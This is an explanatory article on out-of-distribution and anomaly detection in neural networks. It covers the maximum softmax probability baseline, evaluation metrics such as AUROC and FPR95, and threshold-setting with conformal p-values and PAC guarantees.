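# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection, from the softmax confidence baseline to outlier exposure

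## What out-of-distribution detection is and where the Berkeley work began

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data while the model is in use. A small experiment shows why this is useful. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a neural network on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified fewer than 2% of the test digits. They then gave it images of Gaussian noise, whose pixels are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The network labelled these images as digits too, and gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

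Something similar can happen whenever users choose a model's inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier has no label for a face, so it labels the selfie as a dish.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Inside a neural network the last layer produces one raw score for each class on the list, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

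pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum is over all classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. People commonly read that probability, called the maximum softmax probability, as the classifier's confidence.

The probabilities of the ten digits add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so none is left for "not a digit". A network could spread its probability evenly over meaningless input, giving 10% to each digit, but this is uncommon. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute that to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine of the ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the tenth class gets 45%. If the tenth logit is 5, its class gets 94%. Noise therefore gets a high probability for one class if it pushes that logit a few units above the others, and training on digits alone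 does nothing to discourage this.

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had already shown, in 2015 work that Hendrycks and Gimpel cite, that networks classify some unrecognisable images with near certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel added that real digits usually get an even higher probability, so the difference can distinguish real digits from nonsense.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. "Source" is vague, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition even in the founding papers, and wrote their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for OOD detectors. They define a distribution as OOD relative to the training distribution if some region contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's.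 Both distributions are over pairs of an input and its label. In their example, an animal classifier is shown a photograph of a car, and the pair of that image and the label "car" has probability zero in the training data.

Inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where new classes appear, or covariate shift, where the same classes look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a driving example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned the concept, while familiar kinds of object seen at night are a covariate shift. Most OOD benchmarks test only for semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is on the list of labels. However, their formal definition of OOD would include a set of images blurred beyond anything in the training data, so in practice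 the list of labels determines what counts as OOD.

The 2016 paper used a looser definition of OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel included speech recordings with airport or restaurant noise mixed in, as well as snippets by professional film critics, which they gave to a classifier trained on amateur film reviews. The noisy recordings contain the same speech sounds, and the labels "positive" and "negative" still apply to the critics' snippets. By the later convention, both are covariate shift, and the figures for them do not measure the same thing as those for images of unknown objects.

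The later convention also does not suit every use. Yang and colleagues offer a second definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model cannot, or should not, generalise. For example, a hospital may want its image classifier to reject any scan that departs from the training data, even if it shows a disease that the training data included.

How far an OOD input lies from the training classes matters a good deal, and researchers describe that distance by way of a few standard datasets. The same set may supply the training data in one experiment and the anomalies in the next. Five of them recur, and their sizes here follow *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Zhang and colleagues, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*:

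- **CIFAR-10:** 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.
- **CIFAR-100:** as many images of the same size, in 100 finer classes that form 20 super-classes of five.
- **SVHN:** colour images of house numbers, also 32 × 32 pixels, with one class for each digit from 0 to 9.
- **ImageNet:** larger photographs; the usual version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, and a bigger one has about 22,000 classes.
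- **Places365:** 1.8 million training photographs of scenes, in 365 classes.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has classes for automobiles and trucks but not pickups, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. A house number from SVHN, a digit from MNIST or a close-up of a texture is far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution, 200-class subset of ImageNet, in the near group, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 in the far group. They first removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

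The principle behind the grouping is less settled. In the first version of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of domain. The 2023 version groups the CIFAR test sets by image content. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that "similar" has no clear meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet more or less by construction.

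### Four tasks that look like OOD detection

A classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, such as reading a sloppy 4 as a 9. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, another survey, that predicting such mistakes (error prediction, or misclassification detection) concerns inputs from the training distribution. Unlike the noise image, the sloppy 4 has a correct label among the classifier's classes, so a perfect OOD detector would not flag it. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied both problems in one paper and used the same score for both, which is probably one reason the two get confused.

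A classifier is well calibrated if roughly 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Detection doesn't require calibration. A detector computes an anomaly score for each input, higher for stranger ones, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold, so only the order of the scores matters. If a classifier gives 99% confidence to every digit and 91% to every noise image, its confidence in the noise is far too high, but a threshold at 95% still separates the two groups perfectly. The two aims can also conflict. Yang and colleagues note that some later detectors rescale the softmax so heavily, to widen the gap between normal and anomalous inputs, that its output may no longer be meaningful as a confidence.

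Open-set recognition is much harder to tell apart from OOD detection. It requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones, and Yang and colleagues consider this the same problem studied under different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for instance training on six of the MNIST digits and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers take one dataset as normal and use others as anomalies. Because two datasets differ in their low-level image statistics as well as their classes, a detector can use either difference. Open-set work also discourages extra training data to preserve its theoretical guarantees, which rules out methods such as outlier exposure. Lu and colleagues draw the boundary differently, reserving "open-set" for new classes within the same domain and using "OOD detection" for the rest.

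Robustness, by contrast, means classifying an unusual input correctly without flagging it. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) measured robustness and detection separately. It counted correct labels on images degraded by fog, snow or blur, and measured how well a score distinguished images of unknown classes from images of known ones. A system in the real world needs both abilities, but they interfere with each other. Many detectors flag altered images of known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog. When Zhang and colleagues added altered images of known classes to the normal side of their ImageNet-1K test, most detectors' AUROC (the chance that a random anomaly outscores a random normal input) fell by more than 10% on near-OOD images.

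### Before 2016

The problem is much older than deep learning. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of outliers as observations that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". Researchers still use the terms inconsistently. Strict taxonomies, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, reserve "anomaly detection" for tasks that treat all normal data as one group and do not require classifying it further, and "outlier detection" for cleaning a dataset that is already complete. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "anomalous" and "out-of-distribution" more or less interchangeably.

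One forerunner is the classifier with a reject option, which may decline to answer. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the classifier should abstain when its estimated chance of error is too high, given how much worse a wrong answer would be. Yang and colleagues see the spirit of this work in both OOD detection and open-set recognition. The rule depends on the accuracy of the estimate, though, and a network that classifies noise with 91% confidence underestimates its chance of error.

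The one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999, needs no class labels. It fits a boundary around examples of normal data, leaving a small chosen fraction of them outside, and flags every later input that falls beyond the boundary. Training on a single class and flagging everything else is still a standard test, called one-class detection. The one-class support vector machine needs good features. Hendrycks and colleagues mention in their 2019 paper on self-supervision that later researchers improved its results on complex data by feeding it the internal representations of deep networks.

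Open-set recognition came closest to the later work. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) credits Walter Scheirer and colleagues with formally defining the problem, and most of the early methods that followed extended support vector machines. Scheirer's central quantity is open space risk. In Zhang and colleagues' version, this is the share of OOD inputs among all the inputs a detector accepts as familiar. A detector can score zero by accepting a few very plain digits and rejecting everything else, so the measure must be paired with a requirement that the classifier still classify familiar inputs.

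*Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, by Bendale and Terrance Boult (2015), brought deep networks to open-set recognition a year before the Berkeley work began. It introduced OpenMax, an extra layer that uses the activation pattern near the end of a network to estimate the probability that an input belongs to no known class. On ImageNet photographs mixed with thousands of unknown and deliberately misleading images, OpenMax beat a plain threshold on the softmax probabilities, the method Hendrycks and Gimpel would propose as a baseline in 2016. The 2016 paper cites neither Scheirer nor Bendale, an example of the isolation between neighbouring fields that both Salehi and Yang complain about. Its novelty lies more in its breadth, across images, text and speech, and in the standard tasks and measures it set out for others than in the method.

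### The papers and their authors

Dan Hendrycks co-wrote every paper in this line of work. The first page of the 2016 paper gives his address as the University of California, Berkeley, but a footnote adds that he did the work at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where his co-author Kevin Gimpel was based. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, the year the paper was published at a conference. In 2018 Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika of the University of Chicago and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University released outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large pool of unrelated data. The 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues added the prediction of image rotations as a training task, with Saurav Kadavath and Dawn Song at Berkeley and Mazeika by then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Later that year, *Scaling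 Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) replaced the softmax probability with the largest logit and introduced a benchmark of driving scenes. Jacob Steinhardt and Song were at Berkeley, Steven Basart at the University of Chicago and Mohammadreza Mostajabi at the company Zendar. The conference version (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) adds Andy Zou and Joseph Kwon. "Berkeley" is therefore a convenient label for work in which Gimpel, Dietterich, Mazeika, Basart and Mostajabi all took part from elsewhere. Hendrycks himself took his doctorate at Berkeley under Steinhardt and Song, according to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI.

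## Measuring a detector and setting its alarm threshold

If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but catches no anomalies. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore did not compare detectors by accuracy. Two rates describe a detector better: the share of anomalies it catches (the detection rate, true positive rate, or recall) and the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags (the false alarm rate, or false positive rate). Both depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs, so one pair of rates describes only one of many possible trade-offs.

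### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. For example, suppose three normal inputs have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two anomalies have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 catches one anomaly with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.6 adds a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.5 catches the second anomaly. The curve has a height of 1/2 over the first third of its width and a height of 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or about 83%.

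Comparing pairs of scores is a quicker way to get the same number. Three normal inputs and two anomalies form six pairs, and the anomaly has the higher score in five of them, or 83%. In the remaining pair, the anomaly scores 0.5 and the normal input 0.6. In general, AUROC equals the chance that a random anomaly outscores a random normal input, with a tie counting as half. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest reading 90% and above as excellent and anything below 60% as a fail, though they call this reading "debatable" and "imprecise".

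AUROC is calculated by counting pairs, so it does not reflect how common anomalies are. If every normal input in the example occurred ten times over, the AUROC would still be 83%, but the threshold that catches both anomalies would produce ten false alarms instead of one. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, would fall from 2/3 to 1/6 at that threshold. AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, would fall from 83% to 58% in the usual stepwise calculation.

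A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, so an AUPR means little unless that share is known. It also depends on which class is called positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to try to distinguish words in tweets from words in the newspaper. The AUROC was 80% either way, but the AUPR was 98% with newspaper words as positives and 41% with tweets as positives. The first AUPR is higher largely because guessing would have scored 92% there, compared with 7.7% for the tweets. They reported both versions throughout.

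FPR95 evaluates a detector at a single strict threshold. In the 2018 outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues define it as the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies, so lower is better. The example has only two anomalies, so catching 95% means catching both, which puts the threshold at 0.5 and the FPR95 at 1/3.

Other papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, a detector built on the softmax baseline, and treats normal images as the positive class. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of *anomalies* that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images, which is the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate. In the five-input example, the threshold would have to rise above 0.6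 to accept all the normal inputs. The detector would then miss the anomaly at 0.5, and the figure would be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Papers differ on whether normal inputs or anomalies count as positive, which makes their FPR95 figures easy to confuse. Liang and colleagues give the baseline an FPR95 of 34.7% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it 34.9% for CIFAR-10, averaged over several sets of anomalies. The figures are close only by coincidence, since the first is a rate of missed anomalies and the second a rate of false alarms. The OpenOOD benchmark has used both conventions. The 2022 paper on *OpenOOD* treats normal inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as positive in version 1.5. AUROC is the same under either convention, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing papers.

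### What happens when anomalies are rare

Someone who has to respond to alarms will care mostly about precision, and precision depends heavily on how often anomalies turn up. If a share π of all inputs is anomalous, and a detector has detection rate d and false alarm rate f, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one anomaly to every five normal inputs. For CIFAR-10 they report an FPR95 of 34.9% for the softmax baseline and 9.5% after outlier exposure. The detection rate is 95% in both cases, and the formula gives the following precision:

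| Frequency of anomalies | Precision at 34.9% false alarms | Precision at 9.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One to five normal inputs | 35% | 67% |
| One in a thousand inputs | 0.3% | 1% |

At the ratio in the paper, two alarms in three are real after outlier exposure. If only one input in a thousand is anomalous, the same detector with the same threshold raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at that frequency, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of the improved detector's rate. The AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both rows of the table.

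Whether 1% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. A hundred false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable if a flagged image merely goes to a slower, more careful program, but not if each alarm stops a vehicle. Lu and colleagues list the consequences of errors and the delay before a detector responds among the practical criteria that go beyond the standard metrics. Users can't settle this trade-off from a benchmark score, because it depends on the application.

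### Setting the threshold from normal data

FPR95 is awkward to use in deployment because finding the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies requires a collection of anomalies. The deployer may have none, or none that resemble those the detector will encounter.

Normal data, which is usually available, is enough to set the false alarm rate. The user sets aside some normal inputs not used in training, computes their anomaly scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of 5% with 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold goes just above the 950th score, so that the 50 highest-scoring inputs trigger alarms. On new normal inputs from the same source, the rate will be close to 5%, with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points because the sample is limited.

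Setting the threshold from normal scores alone leaves the share of anomalies missed unknown, because those scores contain no information about anomalies. The same threshold might catch nearly all images of noise but fewer than half of the images of pickup trucks. ODIN's version of FPR95 fits this procedure better than the Berkeley version because its threshold comes from normal images alone. It reports the share of anomalies accepted, which the user of a deployed detector cannot compute.

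Conformal p-values make the procedure more precise. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, convert the output of any detector into a p-value, which here means a bound on how often a normal input would look at least this strange. With n held-out normal inputs, and with higher scores meaning stranger, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

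If 9 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. Flagging every input whose p-value is 5% or less gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This is because a normal input comes from the same source as the n held-out inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the top 5% of places is therefore at most 5%. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

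It requires that the new input and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the held-out data not be used to train the score. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, restates both conditions. If a hospital replaces its scanner, new scans of healthy patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the 5% no longer holds. *ConfHit* also notes that researchers have since extended the method to some covariate shifts.

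The 5% is also only an average over the held-out sets a user might have collected. With an unlucky set, the true false alarm rate stays above 5% for as long as the user keeps that set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that hold for a given held-out set with a probability the user picks, say 90%, at every threshold simultaneously. For users who prefer not to use p-values, they use the same mathematics to derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate at any threshold on the raw scores. With the stronger guarantee, the detector sometimes catches fewer outliers.

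P-values can also partly address the base-rate problem. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes a batch of m inputs and a tolerated share α of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms below α, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out set. That dependence does cause excess false alarms in Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers. At its usual setting, the test should give a false alarm for 5% of clean batches, but the rate is about 20% when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set.

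However, the procedure cannot make a weak detector strong. If a batch of 1,000 inputs contains one anomaly and the tolerance is 10%, the anomaly needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged on its own. A p-value that low requires at least 9,999 held-out normal inputs, and with exactly that number the anomaly must outscore every one of them. A detector with a 9.5% false alarm rate at the threshold that catches most anomalies will rarely score an anomaly that high, so the procedure will usually raise no alarm and miss the anomaly.

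### A guarantee on the anomalies caught

Setting a threshold that limits missed anomalies requires some information about the anomalies. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu et al., 2018) shows that unlabelled examples can provide it. The paper's motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects. A classifier is trained to recognise certain species, but each new sample will contain some specimens of other species, which the paper calls aliens. The scientists have a collection containing only the known species and a mixed, unlabelled sample, and they know roughly what fraction α of the mixed sample is alien.

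The method rests on a subtraction. For any threshold, let F₀ be the share of clean inputs with scores at or below it, Fₘ the same share for the mixed sample, and Fₐ the share for the aliens, which nobody can observe directly. Since the mixed sample is part normal and part alien,

Fₘ = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ, and therefore Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α

Suppose α is 10%, and 90% of the clean inputs and 81.5% of the mixed ones score at or below some threshold. Then Fₐ = (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.05, so the detector would miss 5% of the aliens and catch the other 95%. This calculation requires no labelled aliens. The algorithm calculates Fₐ for every candidate threshold and picks the highest threshold at which Fₐ is no more than a target q, because that one causes the fewest false alarms.

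The trouble is the division by α. If the mixed sample had happened to give 82.5% instead of 81.5%, the estimate of missed aliens would have jumped from 5% to 15%. The main theorem states how much data controls this error. With n inputs in each of the two sets, and

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

the threshold catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of all aliens, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee: δ is the chance that it fails and ε the allowance for sampling error. For q, ε and δ all at 5%, the guaranteed detection rate is 90%. It takes about 8,000 inputs per set if half of the mixed sample is alien, about 315,000 if a tenth is, and about 35 million if a hundredth is.

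Liu and colleagues found the formula rather pessimistic in practice. On synthetic data, they aimed for a 98% detection rate and averaged 97.5% with 10,000 inputs per set and one alien in ten. With 100 inputs and one alien in a hundred, they reached only 71%. On six standard datasets from the UCI repository, with a target of 95%, the false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

An upper bound on α is enough for the guarantee, provided that aliens tend to score higher than normal inputs. But overestimating α can cause many more false alarms. In experiments, setting α between 0.2 and 1 percentage points above its true value raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

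Liu and colleagues claim this guaranteed detection rate for a detector of any quality, though a poor detector will raise more false alarms. The outlier exposure paper, published a few months later, is therefore too strict when it describes the guarantee as assuming "a suitably powerful anomaly detector". Even if the scores were random, the algorithm could still catch 95% of aliens by flagging about 95% of all inputs. A guaranteed detection rate is therefore of little use until someone has measured the false alarms that come with it.

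The more serious assumption is that future aliens come from the same fixed distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their frequency may change. This is reasonable for insects in a stream, but it fails for events unlike anything in the mixed sample and for attackers who design inputs to evade the detector. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against attackers. When aliens are rare and missing even one would be a disaster, they see little option but to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

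Conformal p-values need only normal data and limit false alarms, while the PAC method also needs a contaminated sample and limits misses. Neither limits both errors, because that would require a detector that separates normal data from anomalies.

### Why the test anomalies must stay out of tuning

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax and makes a small change to the pixels of each image, so both the temperature and the size of the change must be chosen. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations of 10 temperatures and 21 sizes. For each set of test anomalies, they held out 1,000 images, chose the combination with the lowest FPR95 on them, and measured performance on the rest. With the CIFAR-10 network and cropped Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of the anomalies, compared with 34.7% for the baseline.

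The tuning and test images did not overlap, which is all that ordinary machine learning requires. In anomaly detection, though, the tuning images can still reveal which kind of anomaly the test will contain. The published scores come from adjusting the detector separately for each kind, whereas a deployed system needs one setting for all of them, including kinds that nobody thought of. Liang and colleagues reported in an appendix that the choice of anomalies for tuning made little difference. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless considered their own results "not directly comparable" with ODIN's, since they had set their method's parameters on separate validation anomalies. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, a 2019 paper, found that most existing methods were tuned on the same dataset they were later tested on.

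A fairer test uses three sources of data. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) fit each detector to normal data, chose its threshold and settings with one set of outliers, and measured its accuracy on a different set, averaging over all the combinations. They used equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, which avoids the problem with accuracy described above but doesn't show how a detector performs when anomalies are rare. They also tested an ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal data from one set of outliers. Such a classifier can do very well on outliers from the set it trained on but poorly on outliers from a third source, because it has learned what its training outliers look like. After more than 10,000 experiments, they concluded that two-dataset tests had made existing detectors look better than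 they were, and that on larger, more realistic images the detectors' accuracy was close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues built the same separation into their benchmark suite. For CIFAR-10, they tune on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. ODIN's AUROC is then 82.9% on near-OOD images and 88.0% on far-OOD images, below the softmax baseline's 88.0% and 90.7%. On ImageNet-1K, ODIN still beats the baseline on far-OOD images, by 89.5% to 85.2%. Stricter tuning probably explains only part of ODIN's fall on CIFAR-10, because Zhang and colleagues also used a different network and dropped some of ODIN's original test sets, whose resized images contained artefacts that made them too easy to detect.

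The rule also applies to methods that train on outliers. In the first version of the suite, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the test anomalies. Zhang and colleagues admit that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 uses separate classes for training, tuning and testing.

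## Scoring inputs by the maximum softmax probability

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 has no settings apart from its threshold, so it needs no anomalies for tuning. It works with any classifier that ends in a softmax:

1. Run the trained classifier on the input and turn the logits into probabilities.
2. Take the largest probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP).
3. Put a minus sign in front of it. This is the anomaly score, and it is higher when the classifier is less sure.
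4. Flag the input if the score reaches the threshold.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the anomaly score is −0.94. A second image has the logits 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which are closer together, so its MSP is only 0.51 and its anomaly score is −0.51. With a threshold of −0.7, the detector accepts the first image and flags the second, although the classifier gives both the same label.

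The MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses all the class probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution. Its results closely tracked those of the MSP, so they kept the simpler score.

### A poor measure of confidence but a useful ranking

The MSP is often far too high to be read as the probability that the prediction is correct. The MNIST network's wrong predictions had an average MSP of 86%. A network trained on CIFAR-100 had an average MSP of 77% on Gaussian noise, although a uniform prediction over its 100 classes would give each class 1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the softmax probability has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence".

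Detection depends only on how the confidence scores rank inputs, and the ranking is much more reliable than the scores' absolute values. The MNIST network gives Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gives real digits higher confidence, and the AUROC for distinguishing the two is 90%.

Language models show the same pattern. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 chat models questions from five multiple-choice datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. These probabilities were consistently too high. More accurate models were no better calibrated, but their MSPs were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86.6% correctly and its MSP had an AUROC of 85.5%, while Falcon 7B answered 29.1% correctly and had an AUROC of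 51.8%, barely above chance. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. These models are now old, and the experiment tested only whether the MSP can detect mistakes, not unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting a classifier's own mistakes

To test error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel ran each classifier on its ordinary test set and measured how well the MSP distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones. They used standard networks for images and mostly small ones for text.

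| Task | Test error | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5.0% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 20.7% | 87% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 89% |
| Reuters news stories, 6 topics | 2.5% | 89% |
| Reuters news stories, 40 topics | 7.6% | 91% |
| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7% | 96% |
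| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 89% |

On images, the AUROC falls as the classifier's error rate rises. The text results are less regular. The classifier with 40 Reuters topics makes three times as many errors as the one with six, but its errors are slightly easier to detect. Even when the AUROC is high, most of the predictions flagged as errors can be correct. The MNIST network made only about 170 mistakes on 10,000 digits, and the AUPR for finding them was 48%, compared with the 1.7% expected from guessing. Catching most of those mistakes would still mean many false alarms.

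The MSP has remained hard to beat at this task. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared it with a score that checks whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression. On unaltered test images, the MSP detected errors better in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 5.7 points higher, while the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They argue that a change to the image can flip the label only by closing the gap between the top two logits, which the softmax output already reflects.

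### Detecting unfamiliar images, text and speech

To test OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same classifiers and added out-of-distribution inputs. The image classifiers received noise, scenes from the SUN dataset, or characters other than digits. The topic classifiers received documents on topics left out of training, so the anomalies differed from the normal texts only in subject. The part-of-speech tagger received tweets and weblogs, and the detector scored each word separately.

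The table lists the results in order of AUROC. The last two columns compare each classifier's average MSP on the anomalies with its average MSP on the normal test inputs it got wrong.

| Training data | Anomalies | AUROC | Average MSP, anomalies | Average MSP, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% | 80% |
| MNIST | Omniglot handwritten characters | 96% | 86% | 86% |
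| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% | 80% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95% | 87% | 86% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% | 74% |
| Reuters, 40 topics | 12 other topics | 95% | 47% | 62% |
| IMDB film reviews | Critics' snippets | 94% | 63% | 74% |
| Reuters, 6 topics | 2 other topics | 92% | 72% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% | 66% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% | 86% |
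| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| MNIST | notMNIST printed letters | 85% | 92% | 86% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% | 71% |
| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 5 other topics | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% | 71% |

Some of these figures probably make the detector look slightly better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the normal images in one place as the whole test set and in another as only the correctly classified part. The proportions they report suggest the second. Normal images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 noise test but only 43% of the CIFAR-100 one, although both datasets have 10,000 test images. Misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so excluding them, which a deployed detector cannot do, removes many false alarms. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where the network misclassifies a fifth of the test images.

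Hendrycks and Gimpel had to change the method for speech. They trained a recurrent network, which processes a recording in sequence, to transcribe the TIMIT corpus of English speech into phones, the individual sounds. At most moments such a network predicts a "blank" symbol with high confidence, and a phone's probability rises only briefly, so the MSP would be high for nearly any recording. They therefore removed the blank's logit before applying the softmax, so that the probabilities covered only the phones. They then mixed in background noise from eight settings, including an airport, a restaurant and a street, at a volume that left the speakers clearly audible. The AUROC was at least 98% for every kind of noise, but 85% for recordings of Chinese speech.

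### What the weak results have in common

Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the 61% for weblogs to their style, which is closer to newspaper writing than the style of tweets is, and call these examples "atypically close to the training distribution". But similarity can't be the whole explanation. The MSP detects the left-out Reuters topics with AUROCs of 92% and 95%, although they come from the same collection of news stories as the training topics. Its AUROC for Gaussian noise is only 88% with CIFAR-100, although the noise looks like none of the classes.

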